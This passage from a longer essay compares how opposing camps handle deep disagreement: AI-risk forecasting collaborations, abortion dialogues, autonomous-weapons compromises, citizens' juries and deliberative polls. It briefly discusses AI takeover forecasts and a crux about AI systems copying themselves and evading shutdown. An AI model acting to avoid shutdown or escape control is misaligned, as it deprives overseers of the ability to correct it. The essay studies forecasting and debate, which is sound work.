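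Rosenberg and colleagues organized their findings around four hypotheses about why the two groups disagreed.

### Had they misunderstood each other?

The first hypothesis was that the groups had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, or had not understood them. At the end, the researchers asked everybody for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants summarized the skeptical case much as the skeptics did: extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, and the case for danger rests on theory. The skeptics also summarized the concerned case well, listing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals, and companies' incentives to be careless.

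The concerned group's list began with the claim that human survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics' version of the list left this out, as a reader noticed in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to mention that we should be careful about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely. That is a reasonable argument, but it isn't the concerned group's main one, since they think the danger is fairly likely.

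Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first hypothesis moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because some participants said the other side still misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. In a stricter test, each person would write the other side's case, and members of that side would try to tell these imitations from cases their own side wrote.

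Even so, 80 hours is about two weeks of full-time work, and the skeptics spent much of their effort on the concerned group's case. They had a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Field had suggested that skeptics may not know the research, but that can't be the main reason for these 11 people's doubts.

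### What a good crux is worth

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, in which case events would soon settle the argument. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into precise questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

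A valuable crux must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must change the person's forecast. In the project's illustration, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't, which makes the question fairly valuable to her. A question about an event that would alarm her greatly but that she considers almost impossible is worth little, because she doesn't expect to learn anything from it.

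The project also measured how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The best question by this measure was whether METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Here are the forecasts of a typical pair, under the pseudonyms the project gave them.

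| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To combine the two forecasts of what the evaluators will find, the project multiplies Blake's odds by Yael's and takes the square root, which gives a probability of about 22%. The gap to expect in 2030 is then the average of the two possible gaps, weighted by how likely each is:

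0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than today. The project's published figure is 1.2 points. The project seems to have measured the disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that the answer removes 5.35% of it, and then taken 5.35% of 22.7.

The best crux does little to narrow the disagreement because Blake hardly reacts to it. If the evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate rises by 7.6 percentage points and Blake's by 0.02, so the gap widens. The gap narrows only if they find nothing, which would somewhat reassure Yael. Other skeptics would react more. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but sees only a 1% chance that the evaluators will find these abilities.

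This is partly arithmetic, because a person's estimate today should already reflect what they expect to think later. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something by 2030 that will raise it to 1%. If two people both expected some question to bring them together, they would already be closer.

No single event before 2030 looked likely to end the argument. Several surprising events together might do more, but the project did not examine combinations. The evaluators' verdict was a fairly robust choice as the best crux. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, it would bring 49 closer together than any other question would, while the next best question ranked first for only seven.

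Some questions that people often argue about in public did not matter to the median member of either group. These included whether American economic growth would average 4%, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI.

Each group would be swayed most by whether people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction. This could be group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new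 evidence. Either way, a change of mind in one camp would do little to persuade the other.

The two groups would also accept different kinds of evidence. If experts chosen by the concerned group mostly agreed that the problem of controlling AI's goals had been solved in theory, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%. The median skeptic's estimate, again, would not change. Skeptics would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI interfering in an election on its own initiative, but many of them would not change their minds because of further theoretical work, however good.

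### The next thousand years

The third hypothesis was that the groups differed about the longer term. They agreed on more than their headline numbers would indicate. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 an AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%.

At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

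| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Overall, the concerned group put the chance of such an outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. The groups differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected it in 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

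The skeptics expected a slow transition for several reasons. Some important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots may lag behind software. Societies may decide against using a powerful AI or find it too expensive, an outcome the skeptics considered 20% likely by 2100 and the concerned group 4%. The concerned group thought that an AI with human abilities would quickly speed up AI research and could act through people or computer networks without robots.

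This agreement is real but not very useful. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000, and the groups agreed only after the question was broadened to cover much more than extinction. They would still draw different conclusions about what to do now. There is time to learn from smaller accidents if the danger lies mostly beyond 2100, but perhaps not if it lies mostly before then.

The word "skeptic" is still misleading for some of the group. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. People can therefore disagree by a factor of 200 about the probability of catastrophe yet want some of the same precautions.

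The project asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. But people within the same group disagreed about what such growth would mean for the danger. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would be a bad sign and eight a good one, regardless of camp. Some reasoned that people could profit so much from a very capable AI only if they had learned to control it, while others thought that any AI so capable would be dangerous.

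### Two ways to count the steps

The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews that went beyond AI. One concerned participant described the contrast as "default-success" against "default-failure". Skeptics start from a world that usually carries on, and ask how many things would have to go wrong. If extinction needs five things to go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the probability of extinction is about 0.2%. Concerned participants start from the arrival of a more intelligent species, which was often fatal for other large animals, and ask how many things would have to go right. If survival needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is about 33% and of extinction 67%. (These numbers are only illustrative.) Both calculations are correct, but they give different forecasts because they assume different things about what would happen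 if nobody did anything.

The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments because advanced AI has no precedent. The skeptics replied that such arguments about the future usually fail, and preferred to start from how often comparable events have happened.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what this means. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on all subjects or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the subject, since people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it would happen, while others can point to history. A third answered that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people selected for good predictions.

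The evidence for this hypothesis is weaker than for the others. Rosenberg and colleagues drew it from participants' comments and did not measure anyone's worldview. Researchers could test whether the difference goes beyond AI by asking both groups about an unrelated subject and checking whether they reason in the same two ways.

### How much the project can show

With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants could shift the results, and members of the same group disagreed strongly on many questions. The institute also chose skeptics whose estimates were still below 1% after months in a tournament that paid people to persuade them. This made them less likely to change their minds, and other skeptics might have been easier to convince.

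Most of the concerned group came through one network. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved the specialists who argued for concern. It has given large sums to AI safety and had a clear interest in the answer. Its funding probably did not decide the outcome, since the skeptics were not persuaded, which is hardly what it would have hoped for. The choice of participants may still have mattered, because people from other parts of the field might have made different arguments.

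All contact was by text or video. The researchers ask whether a smaller group that worked well together and met in person over a longer period would do better.

Some of the forecasts were also unstable. The organizers twice asked about a series of accidents in which AI killed growing numbers of people. With about ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said such events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. With an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate, perhaps because the accidents might provoke a strong response. Several concerned participants had also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but lowered those estimates in response to political attention during the project. People evidently don't know very well what will change their minds, which is a problem for a method that depends on asking them.

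Very small probabilities are another weak point. The lowest starting estimate among the skeptics was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. In a public survey run alongside the 2022 tournament, people gave far lower estimates of extinction when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. Commenters put the difference at a factor of a million. Experienced forecasters are probably less swayed by wording, but nobody knows how much less.

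### Which explanations the result favors

The result is close to what the reasonable-disagreement explanation predicts. Well-informed opponents described each other's arguments fairly well and moved a little, but they still disagreed. They could explain why, citing timing, how far to trust theory, and what happens by default.

Group identity predicts the same lack of convergence, and two findings fit this explanation a little better. Each side would learn most from seeing its own members change their minds, and the most worried people in the 2022 tournament overestimated how worried everyone else was. But readers of the report knew the participants only by pseudonyms, so changing their minds would have done little harm to their public reputations.

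Money is a poor explanation for the skeptics' views. Most were superforecasters with no obvious financial stake in AI being safe, and they held their positions as firmly as anyone. Money may better explain the views of the concerned participants, some of whom worked in AI safety, but they were the ones whose views shifted. The venue explanation is also weaker, because the disagreement persisted even though the project gave both sides equal standing and let them propose the questions, with no veto. Reused arguments can't fully explain the disagreement either, because participants had to restate the other side's case and look for something new, and this changed few minds.

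A better test will come by the end of 2030, because the participants have recorded how they would respond to specific events before then. Their disagreement will look reasonable if they respond as they said they would. If those who dislike the answers instead object that the questions were badly worded, group loyalty will look like a more likely explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether a similar project on another subject would give similar results. For heritable genome editing, it would probably work for part of the debate. Opponents who worry about errors could name an error rate they would accept, and supporters could name one that would make them give up. But no error rate would satisfy opponents who reject the goal of choosing children's genes. Similarly, in the debate over autonomous weapons, Arkin could name a number of civilian deaths that would prove him wrong,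 but Sparrow could not. Asking both camps what would change their minds would at least show how many people on each side could be moved by evidence.

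## Dialogues between experts and deliberation among citizens

The forecasters and AI researchers who worked together in 2023 were trying to find out why they disagreed. Many dialogues aim only to help opponents understand each other or write down what they can already agree on. Citizens' juries and similar bodies leave out the opponents and put the question to ordinary people, whose jobs and reputations don't depend on the answer.

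### Six women in Boston

On December 30, 1994, a gunman killed the receptionists at two abortion clinics in Brookline, next to Boston, and wounded five other people. The governor of Massachusetts and Boston's cardinal were among those who called for talks between the two sides of the abortion debate. The Public Conversations Project, a group that designs dialogues on divisive issues, invited six women, three from each side, to four confidential meetings in 1995. The women included Nicki Nichols Gamble, the head of Planned Parenthood in Massachusetts, and Barbara Thorp, who directed the Catholic archdiocese's Pro-Life Office.

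Fowler, Gamble and colleagues (2001), in *Talking with the Enemy*, disclosed that they had kept meeting for five and a half years, for a total of more than 150 hours. Adler (2003), in *The Public Conversations Project*, reports that the talks lasted seven years in all.

The two moderators did not ask the women to look for common ground or a compromise. The women agreed to speak for themselves and not for their organizations, not to interrupt or attack each other, and to use words that everyone could tolerate. Finding such words was hard from the first evening. One side would not say "fetus" and the other would not say "unborn baby", so they settled on "human fetus". Gamble never agreed to call her opponents "prolife", because she thought her own cause was prolife too. The women also listed phrases that stopped them from thinking clearly, such as "murderers" and "products of conception". The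 rule they found hardest was to stop arguing for their own cause.

Their behavior toward each other changed a great deal. In early 1996 a minister from Virginia, who had called the shootings a "righteous deed", planned to come to Boston to support the gunman. The three prolife women wrote to him that he was not welcome. He did not come, and some of his allies accused the women of betraying the cause. They also warned Gamble when they heard of a possible threat to her safety. After a year, a newspaper reporter who knew nothing about the meetings noticed that some activists on both sides had softened their language.

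All six said their views on abortion had become firmer, and that their differences came from two worldviews that could not be reconciled. In *‘Abortion Talks’*, a 2023 look back in The Christian Science Monitor, two of the women were still on opposite sides and spoke of each other with affection.

This account comes from the women themselves, and there were only six of them. We also can't tell from the talks whether good arguments would have changed anyone's mind, because the women had agreed not to press them. They did spend many hours explaining their beliefs about when life begins and what rights a woman has, and one of them, Frances Hogan, never stopped hoping that the others would come to agree with her.

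The case fits the group-identity explanation poorly. The meetings were secret, so the women could have entertained doubts without losing face, and they came to trust each other. If fear for their standing had been the main obstacle, their views should have shifted at least a little. But each still had a public role to return to, and Melissa Kogut, who ran a campaign group for abortion rights, had worried beforehand about how to justify the time to her board. The simplest reading is that the two sides had different moral priorities. The prolife women believed in one universal moral truth that protects life from conception, while the prochoice women believed that a woman has to weigh many values for herself.

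### A compromise on autonomous weapons

A dialogue can also aim to produce a text that opponents are willing to sign. In October 2019 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. Arkin, the roboticist who thinks machines could spare civilians better than soldiers do, lists it among his publications with six co-authors, including Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the best-known campaigners for a ban on such weapons.

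The seven proposed a five-year moratorium, which governments could renew, on autonomous weapons that target people, with some exceptions. They also wanted principles on human involvement in the use of force, measures to stop machines from accidentally escalating a conflict, steps to keep the weapons from criminals and terrorists, and research on reducing harm to civilians. Each side got something it cared about. The moratorium would hold back Russell's main fear, swarms of small, cheap weapons that hunt people. Arkin had already said that armies should wait until the machines met his standards, and the research might show whether they could.

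Russell describes a similar exchange in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In late 2019 a small group of advocates and opponents of the weapons met at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark. They seemed to be getting nowhere until they considered banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. The St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a ban would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft but make it illegal to build swarms of tiny lethal weapons.

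Russell thought this better than nothing but far from ideal. It would allow machines to decide whom to kill, which many campaigners object to, and manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit. He suspected that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are simple.

The Polish philosopher Zając, in *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), takes the opposite view of partial measures. He opposes a total ban and calls the 2019 roadmap a "minimal compromise solution". His longer list would also forbid arming autonomous weapons with nuclear warheads, stop them from changing their own algorithms in combat, and keep private groups from acquiring them. He accuses supporters of a total ban of blocking these urgent steps while they hold out for a stricter treaty that they can't get. Campaigners could reply that a weak treaty may use up the political will for a strong one.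 Neither claim is easy to test, since governments have not adopted either kind of treaty.

By 2022, Russell counted "small-group expert consensus" among the approaches that had yielded little progress. The roadmap's main idea survived, though not necessarily because of the roadmap. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee were still asking in August 2026 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects the operator can't predict. Three months later, the Geneva conference dropped every mention of prohibitions from its mandate. Seven experts had shown that a compromise was possible on paper, but none of them could vote or lift a veto in Geneva. The venue explanation predicts roughly this outcome.

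### Two pictures of AI's future

In April 2025 two widely read essays described very different futures. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, improves quickly and transforms the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

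That July a research center at Georgetown University hosted a two-day workshop, where Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and the two groups revised it until everyone could accept it. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

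Much of the agreement depends on the writers' definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Five of their eleven points are forecasts, and nearly all of them leave some dispute unresolved.

| What both groups expected | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI arrives, AI will spread through the economy fairly gradually | Whether it will probably arrive within ten years |
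| If strong AGI arrives within a decade, nothing will be normal | Whether companies can build it in the laboratory, or only through slow feedback from the real world |
| AI may match expert humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much such scores reveal about real jobs |
| AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight in 2029 | Whether those flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
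| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |

The other six points are mostly about policy. The writers agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the systems, the law to protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but agree that it would be dangerous if a company's AI began improving itself rapidly in secret.

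Shared short-term measures are worth having because a legislator can require an audit without knowing who is right about 2040. But some of the agreement is shallower than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can limit the damage even if alignment fails, while the *AI 2027* group expects those controls to fail against AI that is much more capable than people. One reader commented that the real dispute is whether AI is held back by its own abilities or by the outside world, and asked what evidence in the next two or three years would change each side's mind. The essay does not answer this, though the writers said they were working on indicators that would help tell the two futures apart.

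### A forecast that both sides got wrong

The writers also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science on its own.

In mathematics, at least, this was out of date within months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the blogger djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems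 in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

The word "independently" makes the forecast easier to defend. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until, he said, it "far outpaced" him near the end, and people generally chose which problems to attack. Someone could also argue that the forecast was about experimental science, since mathematics needs no laboratory. But an AI that resolves a question that had stumped mathematicians for 80 years has discovered something new on any ordinary reading, and neither group had expected that so soon.

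Two camps can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement is evidence only if they reached it independently. The writers had read many of the same papers and tried the same models in 2025.

The wording also concealed how unequal the agreement was. The *AI 2027* group accepted the timing of strong AGI "only barely". Its three members gave strong AGI even odds of arriving by 2030, 2033 and 2035, so they must have considered an earlier arrival quite possible. The essay gives no percentages for this forecast, but suppose one person thinks an event has a 40% chance and another thinks it has a 2% chance. Both can sign a sentence that says it probably won't happen. If it then happens, the first person had given it 20 times the probability that the second had, so by Bayes's rule someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor the first by 20 to 1 on that subject. Because a joint sentence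 can hide such an informative disagreement, dialogues about forecasts should publish each person's number next to the shared text.

### Problems that AI safety and AI ethics share

A few willing people are enough to write a joint essay. To connect two research fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with problems that both already study. They found 163 papers that cover both fields, though most papers cover only one.

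In 32 of those 163 papers, researchers tried to discredit the other field, which was more common in AI ethics papers. In another 72, they politely acknowledged the other field and carried on with their own work, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence. In the remaining 59, about 1.7% of all the papers in the study, researchers attempted "critical bridging", stating plainly where the fields disagree while working together on something specific. Coexistence and bridging were both more common in AI safety papers.

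They argue only for bridging problems, not for bridging communities or worldviews. AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want to know how AI systems reason, for example, and how governments could share AI's benefits around the world, but they study these questions separately. An ethics researcher who wants to know why a hiring program rejected an applicant and a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model is hiding its aims could use some of the same tools for looking inside AI systems, without having to agree on which danger is worse.

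Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't claim that this approach is always best. Separate fields preserve different ways of thinking, and open confrontation can reveal whose evidence people are ignoring. The drawback of friendly coexistence is easier to miss, because two groups that share a conference but never challenge each other look united while problems that fall between them go unstudied.

The numbers are limited because a language model scored the papers, and a count of papers can't show how cooperation affects researchers. Nobody has tested whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers see each other's priorities differently after working on a shared problem for a year. The explanation based on money and careers predicts that they would, as long as the joint work counts toward their next job.

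### Asking citizens about genes

When experts are stuck, a government can ask the public instead. Britain did so in 2003 with "GM Nation?", a national debate, open to anyone, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Over about six weeks, people held some 675 meetings, most of them local, and around 37,000 people sent in feedback forms. More than half of these respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% were unhappy about eating GM food.

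Most of the people who came to the open meetings already cared about GM food. Soon afterward, a team led by the psychologist Nick Pidgeon surveyed a cross-section of about 1,400 people and found that public opinion was much less settled. About 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the rest were neither for nor against. The organizers had expected the meetings to attract people who already cared, so they also recruited 77 people with no special involvement in the subject, who met in ten small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and met again. These recruits were less hostile to GM food at the start than the people at the open meetings. After learning more, they saw more possible benefits, for example for medicine and for poor countries, but they also worried more about the risks.

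In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and refused GM beet and oilseed rape, mainly because of farm trials that had measured the effects on wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, soon gave up on growing it in Britain. The debate had let the public express their views but left it unclear how much weight anyone would give them.

Citizens' juries use far fewer people and choose them more carefully. In June 2021 about two dozen Australians met for four days in Canberra to consider human genome editing. The organizers, who included the political scientist John Dryzek and the legal scholar Dianne Nicol, chose people of different ages and backgrounds who did not work or campaign on the subject. The jurors questioned experts, deliberated and wrote their own recommendations. These set conditions, such as strict regulation and fair access, rather than simply approving or rejecting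 the technology.

The British jury of September 2022 considered a narrower question, and its 21 members all had personal experience of genetic disease, as patients, parents or carers. Over four days they discussed whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions, and a clear majority concluded that there were.

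Supporters of editing can argue that the people who know these diseases best deserve to be heard first. Opponents can argue that the organizers chose the group with the most to gain, and that people who fear a market in enhanced children had no seats. Both describe the jury accurately. Its vote shows what informed people in affected families think, but it isn't an estimate of what an informed public would think. Neither jury had any power to change the law.

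In 2020, Dryzek and colleagues had already proposed something larger in *Science*, a global assembly on genome editing with at least 100 citizens, preceded by national juries. It does not appear to have met, but a global assembly on climate change met online with 100 members in 2021, so the format is workable. In *Polarizing Biotechnologies and a Polarized Public*, the philosopher Oliver Feeney sees promise in this stronger kind of deliberation, but thinks it faces barriers that may be impossible to overcome for now.

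The 2015 summit demanded a "broad societal consensus," but nobody was responsible for finding one. A world assembly might at least give the idea some substance.

### Why some groups grow more extreme

Talking can push people apart, although juries are based on the assumption that it helps. In 2005 the law professor Cass Sunstein and his colleagues David Schkade and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups from their own city, and recorded their private opinions before and after. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

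Discussion can push a like-minded group further in the direction it already leans, partly because its members mostly hear arguments for their own side. Suppose six people all lean toward banning embryo editing, and each knows three reasons for a ban and one against. If none of these reasons overlap, each person can hear 15 new reasons for a ban and only five against. They then move further toward a ban, even though nobody has said anything false. People also grow more confident when others agree with them, and some shift to keep up with the group. Professional camps hold discussions like this at their conferences.

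The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades working on deliberative polls, a format that often brings people with opposing views closer together. Organizers invite a random sample of the population, survey them, and send them a briefing that people on different sides have checked for balance. Participants discuss the issues in small mixed groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they take the same survey again. For *America in One Room*, in September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. On most of the proposals that had sharply divided the parties, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. Republican support for making all undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. A comparison group that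 stayed home did not change in this way.

Several differences could explain why the results diverge. Fishkin's groups mix people with different opinions, so participants hear a wider range of arguments. The briefing and the experts add arguments that no participant had brought. Moderators keep a few confident people from dominating. Finally, the participants don't have to reach a joint verdict, whereas the Colorado groups tried to agree on one, which puts pressure on anyone who is still unsure.

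In a Finnish experiment, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped people with similar views on immigration, as in Colorado, but gave them briefings, moderators and rules for fair discussion. The groups did not become more extreme, and those most critical of immigration became somewhat more favorable to it. If this holds elsewhere, rules and information can make up at least partly for a lack of diverse views.

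Deliberative polls still leave some doubts. Whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can influence the participants, though including advisers from several sides reduces this. Some people may refuse the invitation, and those who accept are probably more open to talking. For entrenched debates, the biggest question is whether the results also apply to people already committed to a side. A randomly chosen voter can change their mind and keep their job, but a campaigner or researcher who has spent 15 years defending a position often can't.

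### AI as a mediator

Good moderators are expensive and can lead only one group at a time. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system that does part of a moderator's job, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reason. Five people each write their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements meant to be acceptable to the group. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the best overall support. The five then criticize it in writing, and the system revises it.

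In several experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time. Group members' views were also closer together after the process. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms instead of simply reflecting the majority's view.

The human mediators were other participants who earned a bonus for writing a good statement, so the result does not show that the AI outperforms professional mediators. The five people never spoke to one another, so they avoided the rudeness of an argument but did not build trust as the Boston women did. A program that looks for wording everyone will endorse may also find wording so vague that each person can interpret it in their own way. The phrase "meaningful human control" has appealed to people in the debate over autonomous weapons partly for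 this reason.

A more modest use of AI may be more reliable. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, more than 1,500 people chatted online with someone who disagreed with them about gun control. A language model suggested politer or clearer ways for some of them to phrase their next message, which they could use or ignore. Their partners rated these conversations better and were more willing to respect the other view, though opinions on gun control changed little.

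In a later study by Mellers and colleagues (June 2026), AI helped rival psychologists plan joint experiments, and the two camps moved closer together only after they had new data. A mediator can find wording that both sides accept or identify the question on which they differ, but settling a factual question still requires someone to gather evidence.

### An evening at Harvard

The effects of a public event on people who chose to attend are harder to interpret. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superhuman AI. He talked for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions at the end.

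*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

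That figure overstates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could not take any value between 50% and 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people went up and six went down. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their answers most.

| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
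|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The fall among the experts amounts to only two people, so it means little. The general pattern is more believable, and we would expect it from Bayes's rule. A newcomer hears several arguments for the first time, while someone who has read the literature has already taken them into account.

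Self-selection makes the starting point of these results unusual. Few people who think the idea is silly will spend an evening on a book with that title, so the 70% can't be generalized to the public, or even to Harvard. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%.

The change compares the same people before and after, so the unusual starting point doesn't bias it in the same way. But people who came out of interest are probably easier to persuade than people chosen by lottery, so a random sample might have changed less. People also selected themselves a second time by answering both surveys, while another 40 answered only the first. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the share of people who went up would fall from 33% to about 22%.

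The event had no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The speaker co-wrote the paper, and some respondents may have wanted to please him, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin pressed him with objections, but a deliberative poll would also have given an equally committed opponent 13 minutes. The result would be much better evidence of how the arguments compare if Narayanan or Kapoor had spoken as well.

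### Who changes their mind

People with the least invested in their opinions changed them most. Voters in Texas and newcomers at Harvard shifted within hours or days, while people who knew the subject well or led a campaign moved little or grew firmer. Two of the explanations predict this equally well, because someone with 20 years in a debate has already heard the other side's evidence and also has more to lose by conceding. The Harvard experts' responses slightly favor the first explanation, since they had nothing obvious to lose by changing their answers on an anonymous survey, yet most kept them.

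Dialogue between opposing camps has more often changed what people understand about their opponents, how they talk about them, and which short-term measures they will support together. These changes matter a good deal when the alternative is a shooting or an unregulated arms race. Dialogue has seldom changed what people think is right, or how likely they think a catastrophe is in the long run. Organizers who promise to end the disagreement will probably disappoint everybody, but they have a fair chance of getting an answer if they ask two camps which rules both could accept next year.

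## What changed when events, techniques or rules changed

Dialogue mostly passes on evidence that a participant already had, but outside developments can add something new. A machine can do what experts thought it couldn't, a scientist can do what colleagues had agreed nobody should, or a laboratory can find a way around the disputed step. If opponents disagree because the evidence is thin, strong new evidence should change their views, especially among the people it surprises most. If they are protecting a group's view, each camp should interpret the event as proof that it was right. Laws and treaties work differently, since a parliament can end a dispute without changing either side's opinions.

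### Scoring the forecasts of 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. On four tests of AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to the results that AI then achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
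| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

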